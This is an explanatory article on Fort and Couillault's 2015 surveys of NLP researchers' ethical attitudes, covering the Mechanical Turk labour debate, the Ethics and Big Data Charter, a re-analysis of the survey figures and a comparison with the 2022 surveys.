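# Karën Fort's "Yes, We Care!" surveys and the French-speaking community on ethics in natural language processing

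## Why were language-processing researchers asked about ethics in 2015?

Natural language processing (NLP; in French *traitement automatique des langues*, or TAL) is the computer processing of human language, such as translating text, recognising speech or extracting information from documents. Between June and September 2015, two French researchers, Karën Fort and Alain Couillault, ran online surveys on how people in this field saw the ethics of their work, first among French speakers and then worldwide. They presented the answers in *Yes, We Care!* (Fort and Couillault, 2016) at LREC, the international conference on language resources and evaluation. The surveys grew out of five years of argument, much of it in France, which had started with a fairly narrow issue, the pay and legal position of the people who label language data.

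Most NLP systems learn from examples. In the French sentence *Il est sain et sauf* ("he is safe and sound"), *sauf* is an adjective meaning "safe", but it can also be a preposition meaning "except", and a translation program that picks the wrong one will produce nonsense. To teach a program the difference, people annotate a corpus (a collection of texts or recordings) by marking each word with its part of speech. Developers train a program called a "tagger" on annotated text, then score it against other annotated text. Fort (2017) used this sentence in her lecture slides, *Éthique et recherche en Traitement Automatique des Langues*. A good French tagger got about 98% of words right, or roughly one error every five sentences, and in her example *sauf* was labelled a preposition. Fort wrote that a tagger needs 100,000 annotated words for training, and that the Prague Treebank, a well-known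 annotated corpus, cost $600,000.

That money pays human annotators. A researcher who needs 100,000 labelled words has to find people, decide their pay and contract, and judge whether their work is good enough. This makes researchers employers, as Fort says in the slides, and few of them trained for it.

For a long time, specialised agencies did much of this work. Adda, Besacier and colleagues (2014), in *Where the data are coming from?*, date the change to around 1990, when the field turned to statistical machine learning and systematic evaluation. Corpora then grew from a few hours of speech and a few million words to thousands of hours of video and trillions of words. Salaried annotators could not keep up, so laboratories turned to crowdsourcing, which splits the work into small tasks and gives them to many people online, paid or unpaid.

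Fort came to ethics through technical research on manual annotation, including ways to make expert annotators faster. By 2015 she was at the Université Paris-Sorbonne. Couillault worked at the University of La Rochelle and was active in Aproged, a French association for digital content management. He had led the drafting of the Ethics and Big Data Charter, the group's first practical response to the crowdsourcing problem.

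### The case against Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk platform in November 2005, naming it after an eighteenth-century chess automaton that relied on a human player. A "requester" divides a job into tiny tasks and sets a price for each. Workers, known as Turkers, choose tasks from the list. Prices were very low, such as five cents to translate a sentence or half a cent to transcribe five seconds of speech. Many NLP researchers were delighted. *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Callison-Burch and Dredze, 2010) introduced a workshop on the subject, with a shared task in which 24 researchers set out to create speech and language data with $100.

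A month earlier, at an LREC workshop in Malta, Adda and Mariani (2010) had set out the legal problems in *Language resources & Amazon Mechanical Turk*. They asked whether a Turker is an independent contractor or an employee, and whether Amazon could count as a joint employer. Under US law, the label that the parties choose does not settle the matter. Amazon's participation agreement placed the company outside the relation between requester and worker, and requesters were hard to identify, so workers had little hope of recovering money that a requester refused to pay. Adda and Mariani also saw a risk for laboratories, since one that had agreed to keep a corpus for research use only could not guarantee where the data went once it had split them into tasks for strangers.

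The best-known statement of the criticism came the following year in *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Fort, Adda and Cohen, 2011), an editorial in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. It began with a boast the three had heard at a tutorial, that a corpus had cost "less than one hundred bucks" to annotate. They searched the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for NLP, and found 86 papers whose authors had used Mechanical Turk. The true number was probably higher, since they knew of at least one paper whose authors had used it without saying so.

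Much of the editorial tries to work out who the Turkers were, because people usually defended the low prices by saying that Turkers were hobbyists filling spare time. Amazon published few figures, so the three estimated the number of active workers. In an existing survey, 1,000 Turkers had reported doing between about 139,000 and 395,000 tasks a week in total. A tracking site counted 700,000 tasks a week on the platform, which they scaled up to 5.95 million to allow for tasks that the tracker missed and tasks that several workers repeated. At the rates reported in the survey, that many tasks would occupy between 15,000 and 43,000 active workers, compared with more than 500,000 registered accounts. If the most active fifth did 80% of the tasks, as another source suggested, that group contained between 3,000 and 8,600 people. The scaling factors came from a blog comment, and the editorial calls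 the total conjectural, but even a large error would leave the active workforce far smaller than requesters imagined.

Turkers earned less than $2 an hour on average, but some depended on the money. In the surveys, 20% called the platform their primary source of income and another 50% a secondary one; 20% said they used it "to make basic ends meet", as did 30% of Indian workers. Fort, Adda and Cohen concluded that Turking was labour at least for the 20% who lived mainly on it, and that this group did more than a third of all tasks. Adda and Mariani had estimated in their slides that a task had a more than 80% chance of going to someone doing it as a job, but they assumed that the most active workers were also the ones who depended on the money. The lower figure is safer, and it is enough to refute the claim that Turking is just a hobby.

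The editorial's other complaints came from treating the platform as a workplace. Turkers could not bargain collectively, had no channel for redress and had no guarantee of being paid for work done properly. The editorial did not accept that supply and demand explained the wages, since requesters often had trouble finding enough workers for large jobs or for particular languages. It blamed poor information, because requesters could not tell careful workers from cheats and kept pay low in the belief that higher pay would attract more cheats. Good workers then left and were replaced by newcomers who did not yet know better.

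The most uncomfortable point for the NLP community concerned its own funding. If researchers kept saying they could build any corpus for almost nothing, funding agencies would come to expect that price, and projects that paid annotators properly would lose funding to those that promised ten or a hundred times more data for the same money.

Fort, Adda and colleagues, now including Couillault, extended the case in *Crowdsourcing for Language Resource Development* (2014). Salaried employees at the data agencies had done transcription and translation for years, so moving this work to Mechanical Turk looked to the group like offshoring. The savings were also smaller than the task prices suggested, because laboratories had to build an interface, deal with cheats and correct the results. For a Korean transcription job, requesters had to raise pay from $5 to $35 an hour to find anyone competent.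 The group did not reject crowdsourcing altogether. They accepted that the cost of corpora holds back research, especially for languages with few resources, and that paid microtasks could, under a strict legal framework, help people whom distance or disability keeps out of ordinary employment. They recommended alternatives including games that collect annotations from players, automatic pre-annotation that experts correct, and Samasource, a non-profit platform that trained its workers and paid them properly.

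One response came from Chris Callison-Burch, who had co-written the enthusiastic workshop overview of 2010. Mechanical Turk displayed the reward for each task but not how long it would take, so workers could not compare hourly pay. *Crowd-Workers* (Callison-Burch, 2014) describes a browser extension that records when a worker accepts and submits each task. A web service uses these times and the rewards to estimate each task's hourly rate, averaged over many workers, and lets anyone sort the available tasks by that rate. In a pilot with 110 workers and more than 77,000 submitted tasks, the median worker earned $7.85 an hour.

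That is about four times the figure the critics had used, but it doesn't refute them. Fifty of the pilot's workers were paid recruits, up to 26 were students on a crowdsourcing course at Callison-Burch's university, and the rest had sought out a tool for finding better pay. The pilot also counted only the time between accepting and submitting a task. Hara and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, later found that the median worker earned about $2 an hour and only 4% earned more than $7.25. They noted that such results depend on how one counts unpaid time, such as searching for tasks or doing work that a requester then rejects. The early estimate of very low pay seems to have been about right. The extension could steer a worker to a better requester, but it didn't change the legal relation between the two.

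### The Ethics and Big Data Charter

The French group tried to influence the people who commission and pay for data through a charter on ethics and big data. *La Charte Éthique et Big Data* (Fort and Couillault, 2013) lists the four organisations that started it: ATALA, the French learned society for NLP; AFCP, its counterpart for speech research; Aproged; and Cap Digital, a publicly backed cluster of digital businesses and laboratories in the Paris region. A working group met monthly from June to December 2012, and each organisation then approved the text. The charter's seven writers included Fort, Couillault, Gilles Adda and Hugues de Mazancourt, who worked in the language-technology industry.

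The charter is a form that the supplier of a data set fills in and signs to vouch for the answers. It was meant to give users and funders enough information to decide for themselves whether a corpus is ethical, and it contains no verdict on that question. It starts with a short identification of the data set, followed by three parts, which Adda, Ayache and colleagues set out question by question in *The Ethics and Big Data Charter*.

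The first part, traceability, covers the history of the data and clearly reflects the quarrel over Mechanical Turk. The supplier states who the human contributors were, what contract they had, and whether they were paid by the hour or by the task. For crowdsourced data, the supplier also names the platform, the criteria for choosing workers and the amount paid. Other questions cover consent, anonymisation, and how much of the data was checked and how. The second part, intellectual property, covers the licence on the finished data set, the terms on any older data it includes, and whether an employee or trainee who altered the data gained rights over it by doing so. In the third part, the supplier lists any laws that apply because the data contain, for example, health, financial or personal records.

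In *Evaluating corpora documentation with regards to the Ethics and Big Data Charter*, Couillault, Fort and colleagues (2014) compared the published documentation of the most frequently mentioned language resources with the charter's questions. Even these well-known resources were missing information, especially about who had done the work, and their documentation almost never covered pay.

In her 2017 slides, Fort wrote that the aim was to have funding agencies adopt the charter and base a selection policy on it. An agency could require a completed form before a project began and reject projects that planned to underpay annotators. This would have addressed the editorial's concern about funding, because the cheapest bid would no longer win automatically. Fort and Couillault proposed the charter to the ANR, France's main agency for funding research projects, and to the DGLFLF, the language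 office of the Ministry of Culture. Cap Digital, which had helped to write the charter, adopted it. According to the 2014 chapter on crowdsourcing, "some" French funding agencies used the charter to select projects, but Cap Digital is the only adopter named in Fort's slides three years later. She still listed imposing the charter on all funding agencies as a task to be done.

The charter did no better as a way of documenting corpora. In the survey paper, Fort and Couillault admit that people had "seldom" used it for its intended purpose, but they had noticed that talking and publishing about it raised researchers' interest in ethics, "if not awareness". This was a modest result for a form meant to change how agencies spend money, though it did suggest that there was an audience.

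### The study day and the moral buffer

ATALA held a study day on ethics and NLP on 22 November 2014. About sixty people took part, according to *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole* (Fort, Adda and Cohen, 2016), an editorial in ATALA's journal *TAL*. The programme went well beyond crowdsourcing. The legal scholar Danièle Bourcier spoke on personal data in texts, and Jean-Marie Pierrel on platforms for sharing language resources. *Pour une réflexion éthique sur les conséquences de l'usage des NTIC* (Antoine, Lefeuvre and Allègre, 2014) looked at technical aids for disabled people, which few people would think of as suspect. Fort later noted that people who rely on such aids may lose some autonomy, and gave this as an example of a long-term harm that often goes unexamined.

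In *Journée d'étude Éthique et TAL*, the slides that opened the study day, Fort (2014) repeated that researchers who build large corpora are employers. Under the heading "taboo question: what are we doing?", she then quoted Michel Simard of the National Research Council of Canada. Simard asked what the technologies researchers help develop are for, and how far researchers' moral responsibility extends when those technologies make abuses, crimes or violations of individual rights possible. He also asked what technical or legal measures could limit such uses, and whether researchers even ask themselves these questions.

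The charter dealt with how people make data, so it offered little help with Simard's question about what others do with the finished tools. A laboratory could pay its annotators well, obtain every consent and license its corpus correctly, and still produce a system that a police force or an advertiser uses to read private messages. Fort and Couillault considered this a pressing matter by 2015, and they open the survey paper with the "major threats to citizens' privacy" in which they believed NLP techniques played a central part.

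Fort and Couillault wanted to find out about what they call the *moral buffer*, which they define as researchers' attitude towards the potential use of their research results. In practice they use the term more narrowly, for the distance that researchers keep between themselves and responsibility for those uses. The buffer is large for a researcher who thinks that ethics is the user's business, and small for one who would turn down a project because of what a client might do with it. When Fort and Couillault write that a buffer exists and that there is "therefore room for awareness raising", they plainly mean this distance, and they would like it to shrink.

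The surveys' first goal was to measure how much researchers cared about ethics, and the other questions grew out of that. Until then, only a few dozen people had taken part in the discussion, most of them presumably because they already cared. Nobody knew whether the rest of the field felt responsible for its tools or would welcome any action. Fort later described the exercise as taking the community's pulse. The French survey opened on 23 June 2015, the day after ETeRNAL, a workshop on the same subject at TALN, the yearly French-language NLP conference.

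## What did the two surveys ask, and what did people answer?

Fort and Couillault began with French speakers to check that the survey worked before they took it abroad. They built it in LimeSurvey, a free program for anonymous online questionnaires, and advertised it at the TALN conference, on two mailing lists and by personal email. LimeSurvey counted 212 participants, but connection problems had forced most people to log in again, so the real number was a little over 100. By the time the survey closed on 30 July, 102 people had finished it. TALN had drawn between 180 and 200 people in recent years, so Fort and Couillault considered their sample representative of the French-speaking field.

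The international survey opened on 8 September. In *Ethics and NLP survey*, a call on the LINGUIST mailing list, Fort (2015) asked readers to spend five minutes answering 11 short questions. She invited people who had answered in French to take part again, so the two groups of respondents probably overlap. By 25 October, 263 people had taken part and 200 had finished. About 1,000 people register for ACL's conference each year, so Fort and her colleague estimated that they had reached 20% of the international community.

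Both surveys had three kinds of question. Some were about doing research, such as whether people think about the licence on their data. Others were about the effects of research, such as whether researchers are responsible for how people use their tools. The rest were about willingness to act. Respondents could also add comments, and left 17 in the French survey and 43 in the international one. Fort and Couillault admit that their questions leaned towards more concern for ethics, but they thought the comments gave people room to disagree.

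The international survey dropped the French survey's question about "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because it does not exist in French law and some respondents had not understood it. It also added a question about whistleblowing. On responsibility, French respondents had chosen from five statements, whereas international respondents chose between "yes", "no" and "I don't want to answer", as they did for most questions. This made the results easier to process, though some people complained in the comments that the choices were too black and white. A few questions also changed in substance. The French question about turning down work, for example, covered projects that people had refused or limited, while the international version covered only refusals.

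The table shows the answers of everyone who finished a survey, as percentages. Each person accounts for about one percentage point in the French columns and half a point in the international ones.

| Question | French: yes | French: no | French: no answer | Int'l: yes | Int'l: no | Int'l: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you responsible for the uses of the tools you create? | 75 | 24 | 11 | 52.5 | 44.5 | 3 |
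| Have you ever refused a project for ethical reasons? | 40 | 47 | 13 | 23.5 | 53 | 23.5 |
| Is the public aware of the limits of the tools? | 5 | 75 | 20 | 7 | 91 | 2 |
| Are the authorities aware of them? | 9 | 68 | 24 | 17 | 78.5 | 4.5 |
| Do you consider the licensing and distribution of your data? | 68 | 20 | 13 | 84 | 11 | 5 |
| Do you know how the data producers were paid? | 57 | 25 | 18 | 67.5 | 19.5 | 13 |
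| Do the courses you teach on include ethics? | 15 | 70 | 16 | 19 | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| Should calls for papers include ethics? | 60 | 20 | 21 | 77 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| Would you join a working group on ethics? | 26 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 60.5 | 7.5 |
| Do you know a way to blow the whistle on a major ethical breach? | not asked | not asked | not asked | 34 | 63 | 3 |

In the French columns, "no answer" means LimeSurvey recorded no answer, except on responsibility, where it covers people who said the question was not relevant to their research. In the international columns, it combines "I don't want to answer" with "not applicable", an option that only some questions had. The 18% for French answers on pay comes from the paper's pie chart because the 31% in its summary table would bring the total to 114%.

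Fort and Couillault thought the two sets of answers were much alike, and inferred that concern for ethics is "quite independent of local laws, rules or habits". Some of the gaps in the table arose because French respondents skipped questions. Among people who answered yes or no, 94% of the French group and 93% of the international group thought the public was unaware of the tools' limits, and 75% and 81% wanted ethics in calls for papers. But the inference about local laws and habits goes too far, because the international group included French speakers and the paper has no breakdown by country. It therefore cannot show how researchers in countries such as Japan or the United States differ from those in France.

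### Responsibility for other people's uses

The question about responsibility was meant to measure the moral buffer, the distance researchers keep from what others do with their results. Among international respondents, 105 accepted responsibility and 89 rejected it. Fort and Couillault conclude that researchers "do care about the potential misuse of their results". That is a generous reading, since nearly half of the people who had volunteered for a survey on ethics rejected responsibility.

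The much higher French figure, 75%, combines three statements. Forty per cent chose "yes, it is definitely my role", 34% said the whole team shared the role, and one person assigned it to a single member of the team. Only 24% said it was not the researcher's responsibility. The shares for all five statements add up to 110%, so some people apparently ticked more than one, and the 75% may count them twice. Even so, the French answers suggest that many researchers accept some responsibility without seeing it as theirs alone. International respondents could not express that view, and some who would have chosen the "whole team" option may have answered no.

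Fort quotes three of the 17 French comments in her 2017 slides, all of them sceptical. One respondent argued that ethical questions apply to the use of knowledge and not to science itself, so researchers should get on with the science. Another agreed that the issue affects many fields but doubted that researchers necessarily have to raise it. The third wrote that the precautionary principle (holding back when possible harms are uncertain) and the "cultural exception" (France's policy of shielding its culture from free trade) fed the country's decline.

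The first comment has two versions. It ends by leaving ethical questions to the *utilisateurs* (users) in the survey paper, and to the *utilisations* (uses) in the slides. The paper's version makes other people responsible. The slides' version is closer to a claim that a parser or a tagger is neither good nor bad until somebody applies it, which a researcher could believe while still caring a great deal about particular applications. Either version is an argument against the idea of the moral buffer, since it implies that scientists should keep their distance from how their work is used.

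Fort found no comments like these in the international survey, even though a larger share of its respondents rejected responsibility. So the comments don't reliably show how many people held each view. They come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and in the international survey most of those people wanted to do something.

One of them asked for "a kind of open source license" that would exclude military organisations and any military use of the code. Like the French sceptics, this respondent recognised that other people decide what to do with a finished tool, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the researcher should set conditions before releasing it. Another complained that NLP had made intrusions on individual freedom easier without giving people comparable resources to defend themselves. A licence would do little about that, because it restrains only those who respect its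 terms, so addressing this complaint would take different research, on tools that protect people.

A third international comment said that statistical methods had brought great progress, but that researchers often did not discuss the consequences of the mistakes their systems still made. According to the respondent, they reported scores, which make systems easy to compare, but not the kinds of mistake behind them. This criticism extends researchers' responsibility to tools that people use exactly as intended.

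Nine in ten international respondents thought the public did not know the limits and possibilities of NLP tools, and nearly eight in ten thought the same of politicians and officials. Fort and Couillault called this worrying because NLP applications can invade the public's privacy, sometimes at the authorities' request. Fort's slides include an example of a limit that outsiders may miss. A speaker in a corpus recorded in Orléans mentions that their father founded the city's largest ophthalmology practice. A program that removes names would leave that sentence unchanged, and anyone who knew Orléans could probably identify the family. An official who believed that software could make any document anonymous might publish a great deal of private information.

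The ACL Ethics Committee, which Fort by then co-chaired, returned to several of these subjects in its *2022 Ethics Survey Questions* (2022). The committee asked whom respondents considered accountable when someone misuses an NLP technology or it causes harm. That wording allows for several parties at once, unlike the 2015 version, which was a yes-or-no question about whether respondents were responsible themselves.

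### Refused projects

Fort and Couillault singled out one difference between the surveys: 40% of French respondents had turned down or limited a project for ethical reasons, while 23.5% of international respondents had refused one. Another 23% of the international group said the question did not apply to them, perhaps because they had never been in a position to refuse. Among respondents who answered yes or no, the gap remains, at 46% to 31%.

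Several French respondents pointed to European funding rules in their comments, and Fort and Couillault took up the idea. Applicants for European research money had to attach an ethics self-assessment to their proposals. A form like that makes applicants look for ethical problems while the project is still easy to change or drop. In their 2016 editorial, Fort and colleagues also attributed the growing interest in ethics partly to the European calls and public worry about progress in artificial intelligence.

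The explanation is plausible, but the surveys don't test it. The paper doesn't compare Europeans with everybody else, which would have helped. Fort put a question mark after the explanation in her slides. The change of wording alone may account for much of the gap, since limiting a project (by leaving out some personal data, for example) is a much smaller step than refusing it, and probably more common.

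The answers on refusal are limited evidence, but the best in the surveys, that ethical concern had affected what researchers did. Most of the other questions are about opinions, knowledge or intentions. 41 people in the French survey and 47 in the international one reported refusing a project, which may have lost them money or work. The surveys did not record what the projects were.

### Licences and pay

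In the international survey, 84% of respondents said they considered the licensing and distribution of their data. The French figure was lower, at 68%, but the French question was more demanding because it was about whether people planned from the start for the data to remain available and reusable by others.

Fort and Couillault wrote that these answers confirmed the "real concern for licensing issues" they had seen when they compared published corpora with the Ethics and Big Data Charter. But in that earlier comparison, Couillault and colleagues had found a licence for only half of the well-known resources they checked. Either the survey respondents were more careful than the makers of the best-known corpora, or many researchers think about licences but don't tell users what they decided.

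The contrast is sharper for pay. Most respondents in both surveys said they knew how their projects had paid the people who produced the data. Yet human workers had contributed to 71% of the resources in the earlier study, and none of those resources came with information on the type of contract or the form of payment. The workers' skills were documented for 39%. Crowdsourced resources were slightly better documented, with the amount paid available for a third of them, but they made up only 11% of the sample.

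Fort and Couillault suggest that researchers leave pay out of scientific papers because they do not think it belongs there. If so, journals and conferences could fix this fairly easily by asking for the information, which already exists. But the survey answers do not rule out the possibility that some researchers would rather not publish what they paid. Researchers who know how a project paid its workers may also know that it paid them badly.

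One international respondent wanted to go beyond documentation and build an alternative to Mechanical Turk. The platform would treat workers more fairly and let requesters do things they could not do on Amazon's site, such as recruit native speakers of a language or pay without a US credit card. The proposal was shrewd because these features would give researchers who cared little about working conditions a reason to switch.

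### Training, whistleblowing and willingness to act

Fewer than one in five respondents in either survey (15% and 19%) said that the courses they taught on included any ethics. With samples of this size, the four-point gap could easily be chance, although Fort and Couillault concluded that France was "lagging behind". The low level in both groups is a more solid finding. One reason may be a lack of institutional support, which led one respondent to stop running an ethics seminar for doctoral students at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris after two or three years. Another respondent wrote that in practice ethics applied to "lower members" and not to leaders or institutions.

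The announcement of ACL's *Ethics Panel* (2023) reports that respondents to the committee's own survey still wanted more ethics training for authors, reviewers and event organisers. Benotti, Fort and colleagues (2023) responded directly to that demand with a half-day conference tutorial, *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing*.

Almost two thirds of international respondents knew of no way to raise the alarm about a major ethical breach. Fort and Couillault meant official procedures, such as those governments run for whistleblowers, but some people who answered yes were thinking of misconduct by colleagues. The share who knew of an official channel was therefore probably below the reported 34%. Fort later argued that researchers had no real means of blowing the whistle, and called for proper legal protection.

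Support was strongest for actions that required the least effort from respondents. Three quarters of the international group wanted conferences to list ethics as a subject in their calls for papers, while 32% were ready to join a working group. Fort and Couillault counted 73 international volunteers, although 32% of 200 would be 64. Only 31 people left an email address, compared with 28 in the smaller French survey. Fort and colleagues report that TALN included ethics in its list of topics from 2016.

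The question about the working group also drew the most refusals. In the international survey, 7.5% chose "I don't want to answer" there, compared with nobody on licensing. Fort and Couillault thought that reluctance rose when a question required a commitment or an opinion, perhaps because people did not want to share their views online. The numbers fit that explanation, but the answer options explain part of the pattern more simply. The four questions on which 1% or fewer refused to answer (licensing, pay, teaching and refused projects) are the same four for which the paper's charts show "not applicable" answers. People with nothing to say could choose that option on those four questions but had to refuse on the other six. This does not explain why the working group question drew more refusals than the other five, so the idea that people avoid commitment still has some support, though it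 rests on the choices of 15 people.

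## How far can the answers be trusted?

Fort and Couillault judged how well they had covered the field by comparing the number of completed forms with attendance at TALN and at ACL's conference. This comparison doesn't give a response rate, which would require knowing how many people saw the invitation. They sent it to mailing lists whose readers don't necessarily attend either conference, and they don't report how many respondents had ever been to one.

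Even when a large share of a community answers a survey, the results can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose all 200 international respondents had been among ACL's 1,000 attendees. Of the 200 respondents, 105 accepted responsibility for the uses of their tools. If only 30% of the other 800 attendees would have done the same, the figure for the whole conference would be 34.5%, not the survey's 52.5%.

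The respondents probably cared more about ethics than their colleagues. The French survey opened the day after the ETeRNAL workshop, where some people at TALN had discussed ethics. Two researchers well known for their views on Mechanical Turk sent other invitations by personal email. Anyone who found the subject tedious could ignore the call. But the sceptical French comments show that some people took part because they disagreed with the premise. Self-selection probably raised the reported level of concern, but there is no way to tell from the surveys by how much.

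Fort and Couillault put the raw answers to both surveys online, including those from people who gave up partway. In the international survey, 63 of 263 participants didn't finish. Comparing their early answers with those of the 200 who did might show whether less concerned people were more likely to leave, but it wouldn't account for people who never opened the form.

### Haste and wording

Fort and her colleague acknowledged the surveys' faults and blamed most of them on haste. They had wanted to advertise the French survey at TALN and have the international results ready for LREC. They realised afterwards that some questions lacked context and that people had read them in unexpected ways, most clearly the one about whistleblowing. In the paper, they call time pressure one of the major causes of ethical problems in research, if not the main one.

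The questions' bias in favour of ethics matters more for some results than for others. Agreeing that calls for papers should include ethics required nothing of respondents, so the 77% agreement rate may overstate how much they wanted it. When asked whether the public understands NLP tools, 91% gave the worried answer, "no". A habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes would have lowered that percentage, so it is one of the more reliable figures.

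It is less clear what the 91% were worried about. The English question was about the "limits and possibilities" of the tools. A researcher would answer "no" whether they thought the public trusted machine translation too much or didn't know how good it had become. The French question mentioned only the limits of what the tools can do.

The responsibility questions differed too. French respondents considered the uses people made of their tools. The English version referred to "the usages imagined from the applications/algorithms you create", an awkward phrase that a reader could take to cover anything anyone might think of doing with an algorithm, and few people would accept responsibility for that. This difference and the missing option of sharing responsibility with a team make it unsafe to conclude that French researchers felt more responsible than others.

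French respondents could answer yes to the question on training if their courses did anything to raise awareness of ethics, while the English question specified a class. A smaller share of the French still said yes, so the gap in formal teaching, if it is not just chance, may be wider than reported.

### What remains after recalculation

Missing answers distort several comparisons between the surveys. The table shows the percentages calculated two ways, among everyone who finished and among people who answered yes or no.

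| Answer | French, everyone | Int'l, everyone | French, yes or no only | Int'l, yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public is unaware of the tools' limits | 75 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| The authorities are unaware of them | 68 | 78.5 | 88 | 82 |
| I consider the licensing of my data | 68 | 84 | 78 | 88 |
| I would join a working group | 26 | 32 | 41 | 35 |
| I have refused (French: or limited) a project | 40 | 23.5 | 46 | 31 |

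When people who left a question blank are counted, the 16-point gap on public awareness disappears, and the differences on the authorities and the working group reverse. Which figures are better depends on why people left the question blank. Those who skipped the question about public awareness may have had no opinion, so it is reasonable to exclude them. But skipping an invitation to join a working group is in effect declining it, so 26% and 32% are the better figures for that question.

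The gap on refused projects holds up better. In the French survey, 41 of 102 people said yes, against 47 of 200 in the international one, a difference of 16.7 percentage points. If both groups were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.402 × 0.598 / 102 + 0.235 × 0.765 / 200) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 5 to 28 points. Counting only people who answered yes or no gives a difference of 15 points and an interval from about 3 to 28. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. (The calculation also assumes that the two groups were separate, but some people answered both surveys, and the anonymous forms make it impossible to correct for this.)

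However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for the wording of the French question, which covered projects that people had "refused or limited". If 17 of the 41 had limited a project without ever refusing one, the French share of refusals would fall to 24 in 102, or 23.5%, the same as the international figure. If only seven had done so, the interval would include zero. The real number is unknown, but 17 is plausible. The difference that Fort and Couillault singled out is therefore poor evidence that French researchers refuse more work.

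The international majority for accepting responsibility is also fragile. Of 200 people, 105 said yes, which for a random sample gives a 95% interval of 46% to 59%. Even ideal sampling would have left it uncertain whether most researchers agreed. The French majority is safer, despite the problem with its total. The five statements received about 112 ticks from 102 people. If all ten extra ticks came from people who chose two versions of "yes", the number accepting responsibility falls from 77 (75%) to 67 (66%), which is still well over half.

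The paper's other inconsistencies, such as the two figures for missing answers about pay, are small. The surplus of international volunteers may come from people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The paper gives the number of French volunteers as 28 in one place and 30 in another, while the percentage who said yes to the working group corresponds to 27. These inconsistencies don't change any conclusion, but they are a good reason not to rely on a difference of a few people.

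Most of the international respondents (121 of 200, or 60.5%) declined to join a working group. Fort and her colleague saw a "high demand for action" in the survey, partly because of the number of volunteers, but the refusals make that number less impressive. Many people may have declined for lack of time. Even so, if the people who answered were keener than average, probably less than a third of the whole field was willing to do the work.

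### The surveys of 2022

Three groups surveyed NLP researchers in the first half of 2022, and each avoided some of the problems of 2015. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June. Its six subjects included ethics, the influence of industry and whether language models understand language, so people had less reason to take part or stay away because of their views on ethics. The team advertised through ACL's membership list, at its conference and on social media, sent personal invitations to senior authors, and promised $10 to charity for each respondent.

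They also defined the population before measuring it, as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. ACL's archive contained 6,323 people who met this definition, and 327 of them, about 5%, were among the 480 people who completed the survey. Although this share is much smaller than the 20% that Fort and Couillault estimated, it is better evidence, because the team compared the sample with ACL's own statistics and readers can see which groups are over-represented. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in China made up 3% of respondents but 9% of members. Students were also under-represented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

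The statement closest to the 2015 question on responsibility was that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use for harm. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, with no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed. The comparable international figure for accepting responsibility in 2015 was 54%, but the difference does not show a rise in concern because the questions were not the same. A researcher could think it wrong to release a tool for generating fake reviews and still deny responsibility for every use of an ordinary parser. Another could accept responsibility for a risky system and release it anyway because the benefits seemed greater.

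Opinion was divided in both years, and the 2022 respondents had not signed up for a survey about ethics, so the division in 2015 was probably not only due to who answered. The size of a majority can still depend on the mix of men and women in the sample, since 74% of women agreed with the statement about release, compared with 53% of men. The 2015 paper has no breakdown by gender.

Michael and colleagues also asked about benefits, which the 2015 surveys left out. Among people who took a side, 89% thought NLP had done more good than harm so far. Evidently, people can worry about misuse without being gloomy about the field. Respondents also predicted their colleagues' answers. They expected 57% to agree with the statement about harmful systems, which was very close to the real figure. But they expected only 59% to agree that ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress, and 74% did.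 This is a decent argument for even imperfect surveys, since researchers' impressions of their own field can be quite wrong.

For a second survey, reported in *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked researchers what they do to prevent "dual use", which the paper defines as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. They recruited people through Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit between April and June 2022. They used LimeSurvey, as Fort and Couillault had, but only 48 of 256 participants (19%) completed the form, against 76% in the 2015 international survey. Length may be part of the reason, since Talat (2022), in *Invitation to survey on potential harms and misuses of NLP*, told people to allow about 20 minutes, while Fort had asked for five. Most of those who left had answered little beyond the opening questions about themselves, so their views on misuse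 are unknown.

Of the 48 people who answered the survey by Kaffee's team, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. With so few respondents, the second figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even in a random sample. When asked how they prevented misuse of their work, the largest group, 31.8%, said they took no steps, and 22.7% said they chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse.

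These answers suggest that researchers can sincerely consider misuse important and still do nothing about it. People willing to spend 20 minutes on the subject presumably care more than most, so the share taking no steps may be higher in the whole field. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support, which may partly explain why some don't act.

The Metasurvey's 59% measures what researchers believe, so Kaffee and colleagues read too much into it when they also cite it as an indication that professionals are responsible for minimising misuse. Michael's team had warned that a majority vote cannot settle such questions.

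The ACL Ethics Committee ran the most direct successor to the 2015 surveys. According to ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022), the committee tried to make the questions short and "non-leading", and it let people elaborate on each answer. This dealt with two of the main complaints about the earlier surveys. Recruitment changed less, since LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the 2022 ACL Ethics Survey* (2022) again asked readers for five minutes, and the respondents were therefore people who had chosen to answer a call about ethics.

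The wording was better but not entirely neutral. The question of whether stakeholders knew the tools' limits or possible unintended harms came after a statement that non-experts could deploy many NLP tools off the shelf, which nudges respondents towards "no". "Unintended harms" removed the ambiguity of "possibilities" in the 2015 version, but "stakeholders" merged the public and the authorities, whom Fort and Couillault had asked about separately. ACL's list also includes a question on whether some applications of NLP should not be a topic of research. This is its closest equivalent to the question about refused projects, but someone could support such a rule for everyone without ever having turned down work.

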